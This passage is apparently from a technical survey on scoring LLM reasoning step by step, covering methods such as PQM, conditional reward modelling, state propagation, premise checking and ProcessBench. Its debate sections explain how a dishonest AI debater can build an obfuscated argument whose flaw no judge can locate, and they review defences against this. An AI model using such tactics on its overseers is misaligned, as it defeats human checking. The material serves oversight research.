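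The three figures correspond to three ways of combining scores. The minimum gives the upper limit, so the weakest-link rule is the most optimistic reading of separate probabilities, even though it sounds strict. The product is right if errors are independent. The lower limit comes from a modified sum, which subtracts the total of the doubts, $1 - p_t$, from 1. For solutions of equal length, this gives the same ranking as the plain sum of scores, as long as the limit stays above zero. Unlike the plain sum, it doesn't reward padding, because an extra step at 0.99 lowers the result by 0.01 but would raise the plain sum by 0.99.

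For long explanations, the limits give almost no information. If each of a hundred steps has a 0.99 chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, and the product, 0.37, is only one possibility. Making each score more accurate doesn't narrow this range much, because the range depends mostly on how often errors in different steps occur together.

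### How steps come to depend on one another

Steps can depend on each other in several ways, and they mislead the combination rules in different directions.

An **inherited error** is a mistake that later steps carry forward, as when the seating solution gets 26 tables and then correctly multiplies 26 by 5. Suppose a ten-line solution has a mistake in its second line and correct arithmetic after that. A scorer that checks each line's arithmetic deducts one point, while a scorer that rejects everything from the first error onward deducts nine. The chain rule doesn't determine which deduction is right, because its later terms are all conditional on the earlier steps being correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the question by modelling only the position of the first error, with one extra position for solutions that have none.

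With a **shared false premise**, the steps don't use each other's results, but they all rely on the same assumption. For example, a solution might convert three lengths from inches when the question never gave the unit. If a scorer gives an 80% probability that inches were meant, it scores each conversion 0.8, and the product is 0.51. But the conversions are either all correct or all wrong, so the probability that all three are correct is 0.8, which is the minimum of the scores. The product is also 0.8 if each score is conditional on the earlier steps being correct, because the second and third conversions are certain to be correct if the first is.

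In a **joint inconsistency**, each step could be true, but the steps can't all be true together. If nothing is known about three people, "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Ann" each have a 50% chance of being true. The minimum of these probabilities is 0.5 and their product is 0.125, but the chance that all three are true is zero. Checking the steps in pairs doesn't reveal the inconsistency, because any two of the statements are compatible.

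In the experiments Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, two people argued for opposite answers in front of a judge. A debater might know that two of the opponent's claims couldn't both be true without knowing which was false. Giving each claim a 50% probability didn't express this. Barnes and Christiano therefore made the later claim's probability conditional on the earlier one being true, so the debater could give the first claim 50% and the second 0%.

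A later correction changes the value of an earlier step. "4 × 6 = 26" ruins a solution that stops there or builds on it, but does no lasting harm if the next line is "correction: 24 tables". Taking the product or the minimum of the step scores still leads to the solution being rejected for its false line. A scorer that reads from left to right can't later raise that line's score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* points out that this kind of scoring suits a search that has to judge a partial solution before its continuation exists. In a finished solution, however, an early score may be out of date. The exact sum for the probability that every step is correct doesn't help here, because a corrected solution contains an incorrect step and may still be what the developer wants.

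**Redundancy** arises when two steps establish the same result. Suppose a solution reaches 120 seats by counting tables and then again by counting the seats in each classroom. If each route has a 0.9 chance of being sound, independently of the other, there is a 0.99 chance that at least one is. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.81, which counts a useful check as an added risk. Adding the step scores errs in the other direction, because it gives full credit for both routes. In the additivity test, with a value of 1 if the explanation has at least one sound route, the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

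A missing step can't lower any step's score, because there is no step to score. A model asked for all the solutions of $x^2 = 9x$ might write "81 = 81, so 9 is a solution" and stop. Everything it wrote is true, but 0 is also a solution. A scorer that checks only whether each line is correct will miss this gap even if it reads the whole prefix, so someone also has to check whether the lines together answer the question. Barnes and Christiano added a similar check when debaters made claims that were all true but misleading in combination. They let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer, as well as the claims themselves.

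### Explanations made of separate facts

Adding up step scores should work best when an explanation is a collection of facts rather than a chain of calculations. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied such explanations for about 4,400 school science questions in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*. A typical reference explanation combined six facts from a set of about 9,000. The researchers scored relevance fact by fact, as the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question. They judged completeness for the explanation as a whole, by whether its facts lead from the question to the answer without significant gaps.

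Three experienced science teachers rated 126,000 facts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core). They reported that a fact was hard to rate without the rest of the explanation it might belong to. Two teachers gave the same rating in 61% of cases, although most of their disagreements were by one point.

In one example, the question is what generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is a light bulb. The reference explanation has four facts: a light bulb generates visible light, visible light is a kind of light, light is a kind of wave, and light can travel through a vacuum. Without the last fact, the explanation no longer reaches the answer, however relevant the other three may be. If two facts are both needed, the additivity test gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But a different fact can replace the missing one. A computer-generated explanation used "electromagnetic waves can travel through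 a vacuum" instead, and a human judge accepted it as complete although it had only half of the reference explanation's highly rated facts. If either of two facts is enough, the test gives −1, as it does for redundant routes, so a fact that is essential in one explanation can be unnecessary in another.

In a manual check of 50 questions, the researchers compared three systems whose explanations averaged about eight facts. In the best system, 93% of the chosen facts were relevant, but only 72% of the explanations were complete. In the other two, 82% and 79% of the facts were relevant, and 44% of the explanations were complete. Relevance was a fair guide to which system was best, but it didn't reliably show how often a system had fully explained the answer.

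A sum of relevant facts would also reward long lists. When Jansen and colleagues pooled the output of all three systems, the average explanation had 30 facts, compared with 8 for the best single system. By automatic measures, the share of reference facts included in the explanation rose from 59% to 77%, while the share of its facts that were relevant fell from 74% to 65%. Giving one point for each relevant fact would have raised the score from about 6 to about 20. They instead combined the two shares with a harmonic mean, which rose from 0.66 to 0.71.

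Rating facts in advance can't fully solve the problem of completeness. The teachers' ratings brought the number of relevant facts to roughly 24 per question. There are 134,596 ways to choose six facts from 24, and ratings of single facts don't show which combinations form an explanation. Comparing an explanation with one reference takes less work but is inaccurate. In the manual check, 36% of the best system's explanations counted as complete by that method, half the true figure.

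### When nobody can find the false step

A careful reader of the whole explanation can at least see missing facts and mismatched steps. Debate researchers found a harder case, in which every part looks sound but the conclusion is false, and nobody can find the flawed part.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In one common form, a debater breaks its case into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and the debater breaks that one down further. The person judges only the small claim at the end. This works if an honest opponent can find the false subclaim at every stage. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with what they call an obfuscated argument.

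Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. To defend a false claim $F$, pick a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and argue two things:

- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Since $F$ is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, so nobody can tell which without knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater then splits both claims similarly, using new uncertain statements. This gives four claims, each with a 75% chance of being true, and exactly one of them is always false.

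The true chance that all four claims hold is zero, the lowest value possible when each has a probability of 0.75. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.32, and taking the minimum gives 0.75. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true. A weakest-link rule would then score this false argument at 0.999, and a judge who checks ten claims at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the false one.

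A more concrete example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks a suitable number $X$ and claims that it has no prime factors below $X$ and none above. The opponent knows that at least one claim is wrong, but working out which would be a step towards factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge why finding factors is so hard. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where they could build obfuscated arguments that seemed impossible to tell from honest ones. One reason is that the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of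 a small claim to reach the right verdict.

It may be impossible to write out a whole argument and check every line. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short. A step scorer for school mathematics doesn't have this problem, because it can read all of a ten-line solution and each line is easy to check. Scoring step by step becomes risky when an explanation is too long to check in full, or when its individual claims are too hard for the scorer.

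Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only when it is either small enough that they would find even a single flaw or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) develop a new set of rules from the idea of robustness. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign reasonable probabilities to the subclaims and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

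1. The estimator gives a probability that the claim under discussion is true.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too low or too high, or declines to bet, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities fixes which subclaims count as true, and the argument's own logic then decides whether the main claim does. The prover wins or loses the gap between this result and the probability from the first step.
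5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim and the probability the estimator has just given it. Human judgement replaces the random draw in the last round.

In the logic example, a sensible estimator treats exactly one of the four claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so it gives each claim a 0.75 probability of being true. This agrees with its earlier estimate that $F$ is false, so the prover can't gain anything by pointing to a contradiction. If the prover then bets that 0.75 is too low for one of the claims and a person judges that claim, the prover gains 0.25 if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. The claim is true three times out of four, so the average gain is zero. Only a prover with better information than the estimator about where the flaw is can expect to profit.

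The estimator has to give probabilities to combinations of subclaims because separate step scores fail. If it had given each of the four claims an independent probability of 0.75, the main claim would have come out true 32% of the time, and the prover could have collected a reward by betting that the estimator's original figure of zero was too low. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra subclaim, and the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover can't split a claim into many parts at once.

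An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

The researchers' example is a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. To overturn the majority, the findings of a quarter of these favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be reversed. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, each has a 25% chance of being among them, but the conclusion is certain to be overturned. The conclusion is therefore four times as sensitive as any single study, so $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are.

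A proof in which every step is needed is much less stable. If one of ten steps, chosen at random, is false, each step has only a 10% chance of being the false one, but the proof is certain to fail. So $\rho = 10$, and in general $\rho$ equals the number of steps. This is the same lower probability limit as before, under which ten steps with 5% doubt each can add up to 50% doubt about the whole.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. With $d = 3$, that is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$. The smaller the reward, the more debates developers need to get a usable training signal. In an older form of debate, an opponent who disputes subclaims at random gets a signal of about $1/q^d$ when each round has $q$ subclaims. For an argument that needs every subclaim, $\rho = q$, so the new rules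 offer little improvement over random checks. They help most when the evidence overlaps, as in the drug example.

The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds without either condition. Even if the argument is obfuscated and unstable, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep the average reward for lying close to zero. But the rules also reject true arguments when the prover knows only unstable ways to make them.

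The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a particular debate can still end in the wrong verdict. They are also theorems, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether language models trained under such rules behave as predicted. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error because it defined stability through conditional probabilities of the subclaims. The corrected definition limits how much each subclaim's own probability may change.

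The researchers say mathematical proofs are a likely example of arguments that depend very precisely on single subclaims. They suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

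## Scoring a step together with the steps it rests on

In the coat problem, nobody can judge "the answer is $x$" without seeing the line that defines $x$. The simplest solution is to let the scorer read every earlier line. Other methods also link the scores of a solution's steps during training, or identify which earlier steps a step uses and check it against only those. The added structure requires more labels or computation, and it can be wrong.

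### Reading everything before the step

Most trained step scorers already take the whole prefix as input. This takes little compute, since one pass over the solution produces all the scores, and in principle it is enough to solve the coat problem. But a scorer may still not use the earlier lines in its input.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, measured how often this happens. They gave general-purpose language models the question and all the steps so far, including any false ones, and asked whether the latest step was correct, wrong in itself, or an accumulation error. An accumulation error is sound reasoning from a false earlier line, such as "26 × 5 = 130" when that line supplied a wrong number. On faulty solutions to GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 97% of the correct steps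 and 61% of the steps that were wrong in themselves, but only 12% of the accumulation errors. GPT-4o recognised 13% of the accumulation errors.

These models had no special training as scorers, and a trained scorer may do better. But the usual training helps little because, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* points out, the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per prefix, with nothing to relate them. If a score means "no error so far", it should never rise from one step to the next, because the longer prefix contains the shorter one. A score of 0.3 followed by 0.9 is therefore inconsistent, but the loss doesn't penalize this.

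Reading the prefix also does nothing about later corrections, which the scorer hasn't seen yet when it rates a line.

### Ranking the steps of one solution

PQM, the ranking method that Jia and colleagues used as a baseline, comes from Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*. Its score is the chance of a right final answer on a log-odds scale,

$$Q_t = \log \frac{q_t}{1-q_t}.$$

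Li and Li assume that a good model usually follows a correct prefix with a correct step, and that it reaches the right answer more often from a correct prefix than from a faulty one. Under these assumptions, $Q$ rises with each correct step, because fewer chances to go wrong remain, and falls with each wrong step, because fewer chances to recover remain. The correct steps $c_1, c_2, \dots$ of a solution therefore all score above $Q_0$, the value before the first step, in rising order, and the wrong steps $w_1, w_2, \dots$ all score far below it, in falling order.

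To check this, they took 256 solutions and had Llama 3.1 70B continue each prefix 32 times. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

The training loss rewards the scorer for reproducing the order:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{i=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_i}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w + \zeta}}.$$

Here $C$ and $W$ are the sets of correct and wrong steps, the term for $t=0$ stands for the question alone, with its score fixed at 0, and $\zeta$ is a margin. In the wrong solution to the seating problem, one correct step scores 0.5 and two wrong ones score −5 and −6, so the loss with a margin of 4 is 1.06. If the first wrong step scored −1 instead, the order would stay the same but the loss would rise to 5.68. To keep the loss low, a scorer therefore has to score wrong steps far below the correct ones, which it can't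 do by judging each step separately.

Li and Li trained step scorers on the Math-Shepherd labels and used them to choose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, rating each solution by its lowest step score. With solutions from Llama 3 70B, PQM picked a right answer for 51.4% of the problems, against 39.8% for a scorer trained with cross-entropy. That result used a margin of 2, and with the same margin PQM did worse than cross-entropy on solutions from the two other models. With a margin of 4, PQM beat cross-entropy on all three, by 8.0, 2.6 and 2.0 percentage points, so the gain looks real but smaller than the 11.6 points in the first result.

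They also tried a version of the loss that ranks the wrong steps among themselves, in line with the theory, but it mostly did worse. In the Math-Shepherd labels, every step after the first error is marked wrong without being checked, so the order of the later steps is largely noise.

One of the paper's examples shows both the strength of the ranking and its main gap. A model had to solve $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$ and made a sign error in the fourth of seven steps. The cross-entropy scorer's estimate fell only from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step, whereas PQM's fell from 0.48 to 0.004. In the sixth step the model wrote $(x-5)(x-1) = 0$, which doesn't follow from the fifth step but is the correct factorisation for the original problem. PQM's estimate fell again, to 0.002. The theory requires the score to keep falling after an error, even if a later line is right. The final answer, "5 and 1", was still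 wrong, because 1 doesn't satisfy the original equation.

It also requires every correct step to score higher than the one before. Restating the question or making a true remark that leads nowhere should therefore raise the score, even though a dead end can lower the real chance of success.

*Linking Process to Outcome* raises another objection, that scores from different solutions aren't comparable because adding a constant to every score in a solution leaves their order unchanged. That is slightly too strong, because the loss fixes the question's own score at 0. But that score is 0 for every question, easy or hard, and the loss doesn't set how far above 0 a correct step should be. Best-of-N selection compares whole solutions, so it needs a scale as well as an order.

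### The chance of a first error

Conditional reward modelling, the chain-rule method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, supplies such a scale. Its scorer predicts $h(t)$, the chance of a first error at step $t$ if the reasoning was sound until then. Multiplying the values of $1-h$ up to step $t$ gives $S(t)$, the chance that the solution is still sound. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = \log\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

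The rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. None of them is above zero, so padding can't raise the total.

The following table works through the wrong seating solution with invented values of $h$.

| Step | $h(t)$ | $S(t)$ | Reward $r_t$ | Chance that the first error is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 4 classrooms with 6 tables each." | 0.02 | 0.980 | −0.02 | 0.020 |
| "4 × 6 = 26, so there are 26 tables." | 0.80 | 0.196 | −1.61 | 0.784 |
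| "26 × 5 = 130, so 130 pupils can sit down." | 0.10 | 0.176 | −0.11 | 0.020 |

The rewards sum to −1.74, the logarithm of 0.176, and nearly all of that comes from the false multiplication.

For a solution with a wrong answer, the loss has one part for the outcome and one for the location of the first error. Writing $p(2)$ for the chance that the first error is at the second step, we get

$$-\log\big(1-S(3)\big) - \log p(2) = 0.194 + 0.243 = 0.437.$$

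Now suppose the scorer places the error on the wrong line, with $h$ values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.80. $S(3)$ is still 0.176, so the outcome part is still 0.194. But $p(2)$ falls to 0.098, so the location part rises to 2.323. Checking only the final answer therefore wouldn't distinguish the two scorers.

The experiments support this. The researchers chose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and varied how many faulty solutions had their first error labelled. The method picked a right answer for 56.6% of the problems with all of those labels, 55.0% with half of them, 47.6% with a tenth and 38.2% with none, compared with 44.8% for a majority vote. In practice, the labels mostly resolve the ambiguity about which step is to blame, though the paper credits the chain rule.

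With full labels, the improvement over other scorers in best-of-N selection was modest. PQM reached 55.8% and an ordinary step scorer 54.6%. The researchers combined step scores by taking the minimum for both of these and the product for their own method, so part of the difference may come from the combination rule. All three scorers often failed to pick a correct solution when one was available, since at least one of the 128 solutions was right for 90.2% of the problems.

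The method did better in beam search, where the scorer must compare partial solutions with different openings. With 100 samples per problem and scorers built on a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 64.1% on the same MATH problems, compared with 61.1% for PQM and 60.1% for the ordinary scorer. On problems from Chinese university entrance exams, it reached 48.4%, compared with 43.8% for the best of the others. When choosing among 64 explanations, it beat the ordinary scorer by 2.0 to 6.1 points in all five MMLU-Pro subjects tested, although PQM did slightly better in health.

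The scorer takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but its definition of an error doesn't allow for recovery. A "wrong state" here is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, and $S(t)$ can only stay level or fall. This also causes a problem in training when a solution contains an error that is later corrected. The final answer is right, so the loss is $-\log S(T)$, and minimizing it lowers $h$ at every step, including the false one. The scorer then learns to give a false step a low $h$ before it has seen the correction.

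### Letting a solution recover

Reasoning-state propagation adds the missing route back. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a prefix is in one of two states: valid, or containing an error that nobody has yet fixed. For each step the scorer predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils a valid prefix, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an invalid one. If $g_t$ is the probability that the prefix is valid after step $t$, then

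$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

Setting every $\beta_t$ to zero gives back the product from conditional reward modelling.

Suppose the model in the seating problem writes "4 × 6 = 26" and then "wait, 4 × 6 is 24".

| Step | Break $\alpha_t$ | Repair $\beta_t$ | $g_t$ | $g_t$ without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 4 classrooms with 6 tables each." | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
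| "4 × 6 = 26, so there are 26 tables." | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24." | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.916 | 0.192 |

The false line keeps its low score, which is fair, and the solution's score becomes high again. A developer ranking finished solutions can use the last value of $g_t$ and ignore the earlier drop.

The method needs only two marker tokens after each step and two small prediction networks on top of the language model. It can also learn from solutions labelled only for whether the final answer was right, because the loss on the last state passes back through the chain to earlier steps. The researchers used a fifth of PRM800K for step labels and mixed in three times as many solutions with final-answer labels.

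Beam search reached 79.8% on MATH problems using a 4-billion-parameter scorer with transitions between states, keeping four partial solutions at each step and generating twelve continuations of each. A scorer with the same two kinds of label but no transitions reached 75.6%. In best-of-N selection, averaged over six models that wrote the solutions, the lead shrank to 0.8 points (74.4% against 73.6%). Zhang and colleagues' step scorer, trained on many more step labels, reached 74.1% in that test. It was clearly better at locating first errors, with an F1 of 70.5 on ProcessBench against 65.8.

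Repair accounts for only part of the gain. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered beam search accuracy by 3.3 points, ProcessBench F1 by 1.3 and best-of-N accuracy by 0.8. Blocking the final-answer signal from reaching earlier transitions lowered beam search accuracy even more, by 6.7 points.

There is also some doubt about whether the scorer really carries a state forward. The update formula can be rearranged as

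$$g_t = \beta_t + (1-\alpha_t-\beta_t)\,g_{t-1},$$

so $1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$ measures how much the previous state matters. Its median in the trained scorer was 0.092. At a typical step, switching the previous state from certainly invalid to certainly valid would raise the new score by only 0.09, and after two such steps the effect would be below 0.01. For a genuine repair, a low value makes sense. For an ordinary step such as copying a number, it should be close to 1, because copying neither breaks nor fixes anything. The researchers describe the propagation as selective. Another reading is that the scorer mostly judges each prefix afresh, much as an ordinary one does, and that the chain helps mainly by bringing in the final-answer labels.

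A lack of suitable examples may be one cause. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so their labels contain no repairs. To check the predicted transitions, the researchers had a language model label about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. Repair scores were generally higher where the model had labelled a real recovery. *Beyond the First Error* addresses the shortage of repair examples by labelling later steps according to whether they build on a mistake or correct it. Those labels would suit a scorer that predicts a repair probability, since it needs examples of repair.

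Having only two states also loses information. If a solution contains two separate errors and fixes one, the prefix is still invalid, but the state doesn't record which error remains or which later lines depend on it.

### Checking a step against its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues record those dependencies explicitly. They define the premises $P_i$ of a step $s_i$ as a set of earlier steps with two properties. Someone can verify $s_i$ from $P_i$ alone, and this stops being possible if any member of $P_i$ is missing. Their procedure then works as follows:

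1. A language model reads each step with everything before it and lists the step's premises.
2. The model checks the step's calculations with no other steps in view.
3. It checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, and with nothing else in view.
4. A program follows the links and marks any step that passed both checks but rests on a false premise as an accumulation error.

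In the earlier solution with the lines "4 × 6 = 26 tables", "6 × 5 = 30 seats in each classroom" and "4 × 30 = 120", only the first line is false. The other two don't rest on it, so both stay correct. If the solution had continued with "26 × 5 = 130" instead, the program would have marked that line as an accumulation error. A rule that rejects everything after the first error would wrongly reject the two correct lines, and a line-by-line arithmetic check would wrongly accept "26 × 5 = 130".

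The test solutions came from four collections of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and found four discrepancies in the premises and five in the errors. On the faulty GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 70B now caught 58% of the accumulation errors, up from 12%, and 75% of the steps that were wrong in themselves, up from 61%, but its accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%.

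The bigger models improved on all four datasets, but a weak model can get worse. On MATH, the overall accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 60.2% to 54.9% because it accepted only 51% of the steps in correct solutions, down from 91%.

The explanation offered for the gains, that irrelevant lines distract the checker, is plausible. But the model also had to choose among all the labels in one answer when given the full prefix, whereas with premises it answered narrower questions and a program worked out the accumulation errors. Some of the improvement, especially on accumulation errors, probably comes from splitting up the task this way.

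Giving the larger Llama the reference premises instead of its own made almost no difference to its accuracy. The model had found about 97% of the reference premises on each collection. It also listed many premises that weren't in the reference, around 30% of its list on MATH problems. Mukherjee and colleagues regard these extras as harmless, because the checker can still verify a step when given more premises than it needs.

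Extra links can cause errors in the last stage of the procedure, however. If the model wrongly links "4 × 30 = 120" to the false line about 26 tables, the program marks a correct step as an accumulation error. If the model misses the link between "26 × 5 = 130" and "4 × 6 = 26", the program marks an accumulation error as correct, because the multiplication in that step is right.

The definition also assumes that each step has one set of premises. If a solution reaches 120 by two separate routes, that step has two sets, and either is enough to support it. If the model lists the premises from a route that contains a mistake, the program rejects the conclusion even though the other route still supports it.

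This method takes far more computation than a single pass. A ten-step solution needs about ten requests to find the premises and twenty to check the steps. Asking about every pair of steps would take 45 requests just to find the premises, and it worked less well. On correct GSM8K solutions, 75% of the premises GPT-4o listed this way were right, compared with 89% using one request per step, because the model often counted steps that mattered only indirectly as premises.

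Premise links don't help when claims conflict but don't rest on one another. For example, Ann is said to be older than Ben, Ben older than Carl, and Carl older than Ann, but none of these claims is a premise of another. The graph also leaves out any fact that the solution needs but never mentions.

### Keeping only the claims that still have support

Links between steps can also decide which parts of an answer to keep. A filter that removes doubtful claims one at a time may delete a line and leave behind another that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) contrasts this independent filtering with a coherent kind, which keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. If $K$ is the set of kept claims, the condition is

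$$s_i \in K \;\Rightarrow\; P_i \subseteq K.$$

The paper's example is a solution that finds two unknown coordinates, $p$ and $q$, from the slope of a line:

1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. So p = 8.
5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11.
7. So q = −16.5.
8. Therefore p + q = −8.5.

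The seventh line is wrong, since $q$ is −21.5. The eighth line adds its two numbers correctly, so a filter that checks each claim separately could remove the seventh and keep the eighth, leaving a false conclusion with no visible source. It could also drop the first line and keep the sixth, and a reader would not know where −3/2 came from. A coherent filter that removes the seventh line must also remove the eighth. The remaining six lines are true and form a connected argument, though they no longer answer the question.

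Only 21 of the 256 ways to keep or drop eight lines meet the condition that every kept line has its support. The value of keeping the sixth line depends on whether the first is also kept, and a sum of isolated claim scores can't represent that dependence.

"Conformal" refers to statistical methods that use labelled examples to choose a cut-off, keeping the average error rate on new cases below a chosen level. The guarantee does not apply to each individual answer, and it requires labelled examples that resemble the questions people will ask.

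Filtering for coherence loses information. If the filter wrongly removes an early step, it also removes every step that depends on it. When each step uses the one before, wrongly removing the first step removes the whole solution. An extra link between steps has a similar effect on a smaller scale, while a missing link lets an unsupported claim through.

### Separate scores and a joint reward

Developers can score each step separately and account for the dependence between steps when they train the models that write them, instead of giving the scorer more context. Gao, Liang and colleagues do this in *DeCoRL*, which splits the work among nine specialised models, or modules, for jobs such as parsing the problem, calculating and checking facts. The modules all receive the same problem and work at the same time without seeing one another's output. A fixed procedure then combines their contributions.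 The main attraction is speed, and Gao and colleagues report that waiting time on complex tasks fell 3.8-fold.

Each module's reward has two halves. The local half is a reward model's score for the module's output, judged with only the problem in view. The other half measures what the module adds to the whole:

$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R(O_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[R(O_{\text{full}}) - R(O_{\text{full}} \text{ without } O_i)\big],$$

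where $O_i$ is the output of module $i$ and $O_{\text{full}}$ the joined result. Training first updates one module at a time with the others frozen, and then updates all of them together on the reward for the full result.

Suppose one module writes the opening of the coat solution, another writes the ending, and each gets a local score of 0.9. If the two parts fit, the full solution is worth 1 and removing either part reduces that to 0, so each module gets 0.95. If they don't fit, the full solution is already worth 0 and removing either part changes nothing, so each module gets 0.45. The second half of the reward therefore measures whether the parts fit, which the local scores don't. But the modules can't adapt to each other on a particular problem, because neither receives the other's text. They can only learn a fixed convention, such as always letting $x$ be the price before tax.

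Conventions don't cover every way a step can depend on earlier ones. In one of the paper's examples, a factory has to produce 180 widgets on two machines. One sub-step gives the faster machine's output as 120, and the next begins "Machine A must make remaining 60 widgets". A module that receives only the problem would have to repeat the earlier calculation to find that 60 are left.

Gao and colleagues also state that the modules' contributions never add up to more than the value of the full solution. This is false whenever two parts are both necessary. In the coat example, each part contributes 1, so the total is 2 for a solution worth 1. If two parts are redundant, removing either one changes nothing, so both contributions are 0 and neither module gets credit for a correct result. Measuring the contributions also takes a lot of computation, since nine modules require ten scores for complete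 or nearly complete solutions on top of the nine local ones. The reward model that judges the complete solution must still detect the mismatch itself, which leaves the difficult judgment to an outcome scorer.

On RM-Bench, which tests how well reward models tell better responses from worse ones, the largest version scored 80.8%, and the best earlier model in the comparison scored 70.1%. The models were built on different base models and range from 7 to 340 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead comes from the contribution reward.

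## Testing a step scorer before relying on it

Developers usually test a step scorer by checking whether it finds known errors or whether it picks explanations with correct answers. The two tests often give conflicting results. Neither directly shows whether the scorer detects that one step depends on another. Testing for that requires deliberately altered explanations.

### Finding the first wrong step

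Most of the F1 scores in earlier sections come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote solutions to problems from four collections, and experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. A scorer has to identify that step or report that the solution has no error. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions. Three annotators had to agree on each label, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three out of five agreed.

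| Source of problems | Level | Faulty solutions | Sound solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 207 | 193 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 594 | 406 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 661 | 339 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 759 | 241 | 51.8% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of $a$, the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer names the correct step, and $b$, the share of sound solutions that it accepts:

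$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A scorer with $a$ = 30% and $b$ = 90% has an F1 of 2 × 0.30 × 0.90 / 1.20 = 45%. The plain average, 60%, is misleading because a scorer can average 50% by accepting every solution. One small coding model came close to this on Omni-MATH. It accepted 98.3% of the sound solutions and located 0.9% of the errors, for an average of 49.6% and an F1 of 1.8%.

F1 doesn't show how far apart the two rates are, since 90% and 30% also give 45%. Rejecting most of the sound solutions may be acceptable when choosing among a thousand candidates, but not when a person has to recheck every flagged line, so both rates are worth reporting. The rate for faulty solutions is usually the lower one, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also found.

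A scorer's F1 also depends on the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For scorers that output a number, Zheng and colleagues set this threshold on GSM8K. One such scorer got an F1 of 22.9 on OlympiadBench with that threshold and 27.1 with the best threshold for OlympiadBench. The higher figure overstates the scorer's performance because choosing that threshold uses the test's own labels. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which applies the same F1 to nine areas of logic and science, avoids this problem by choosing thresholds on separate development questions from each field.

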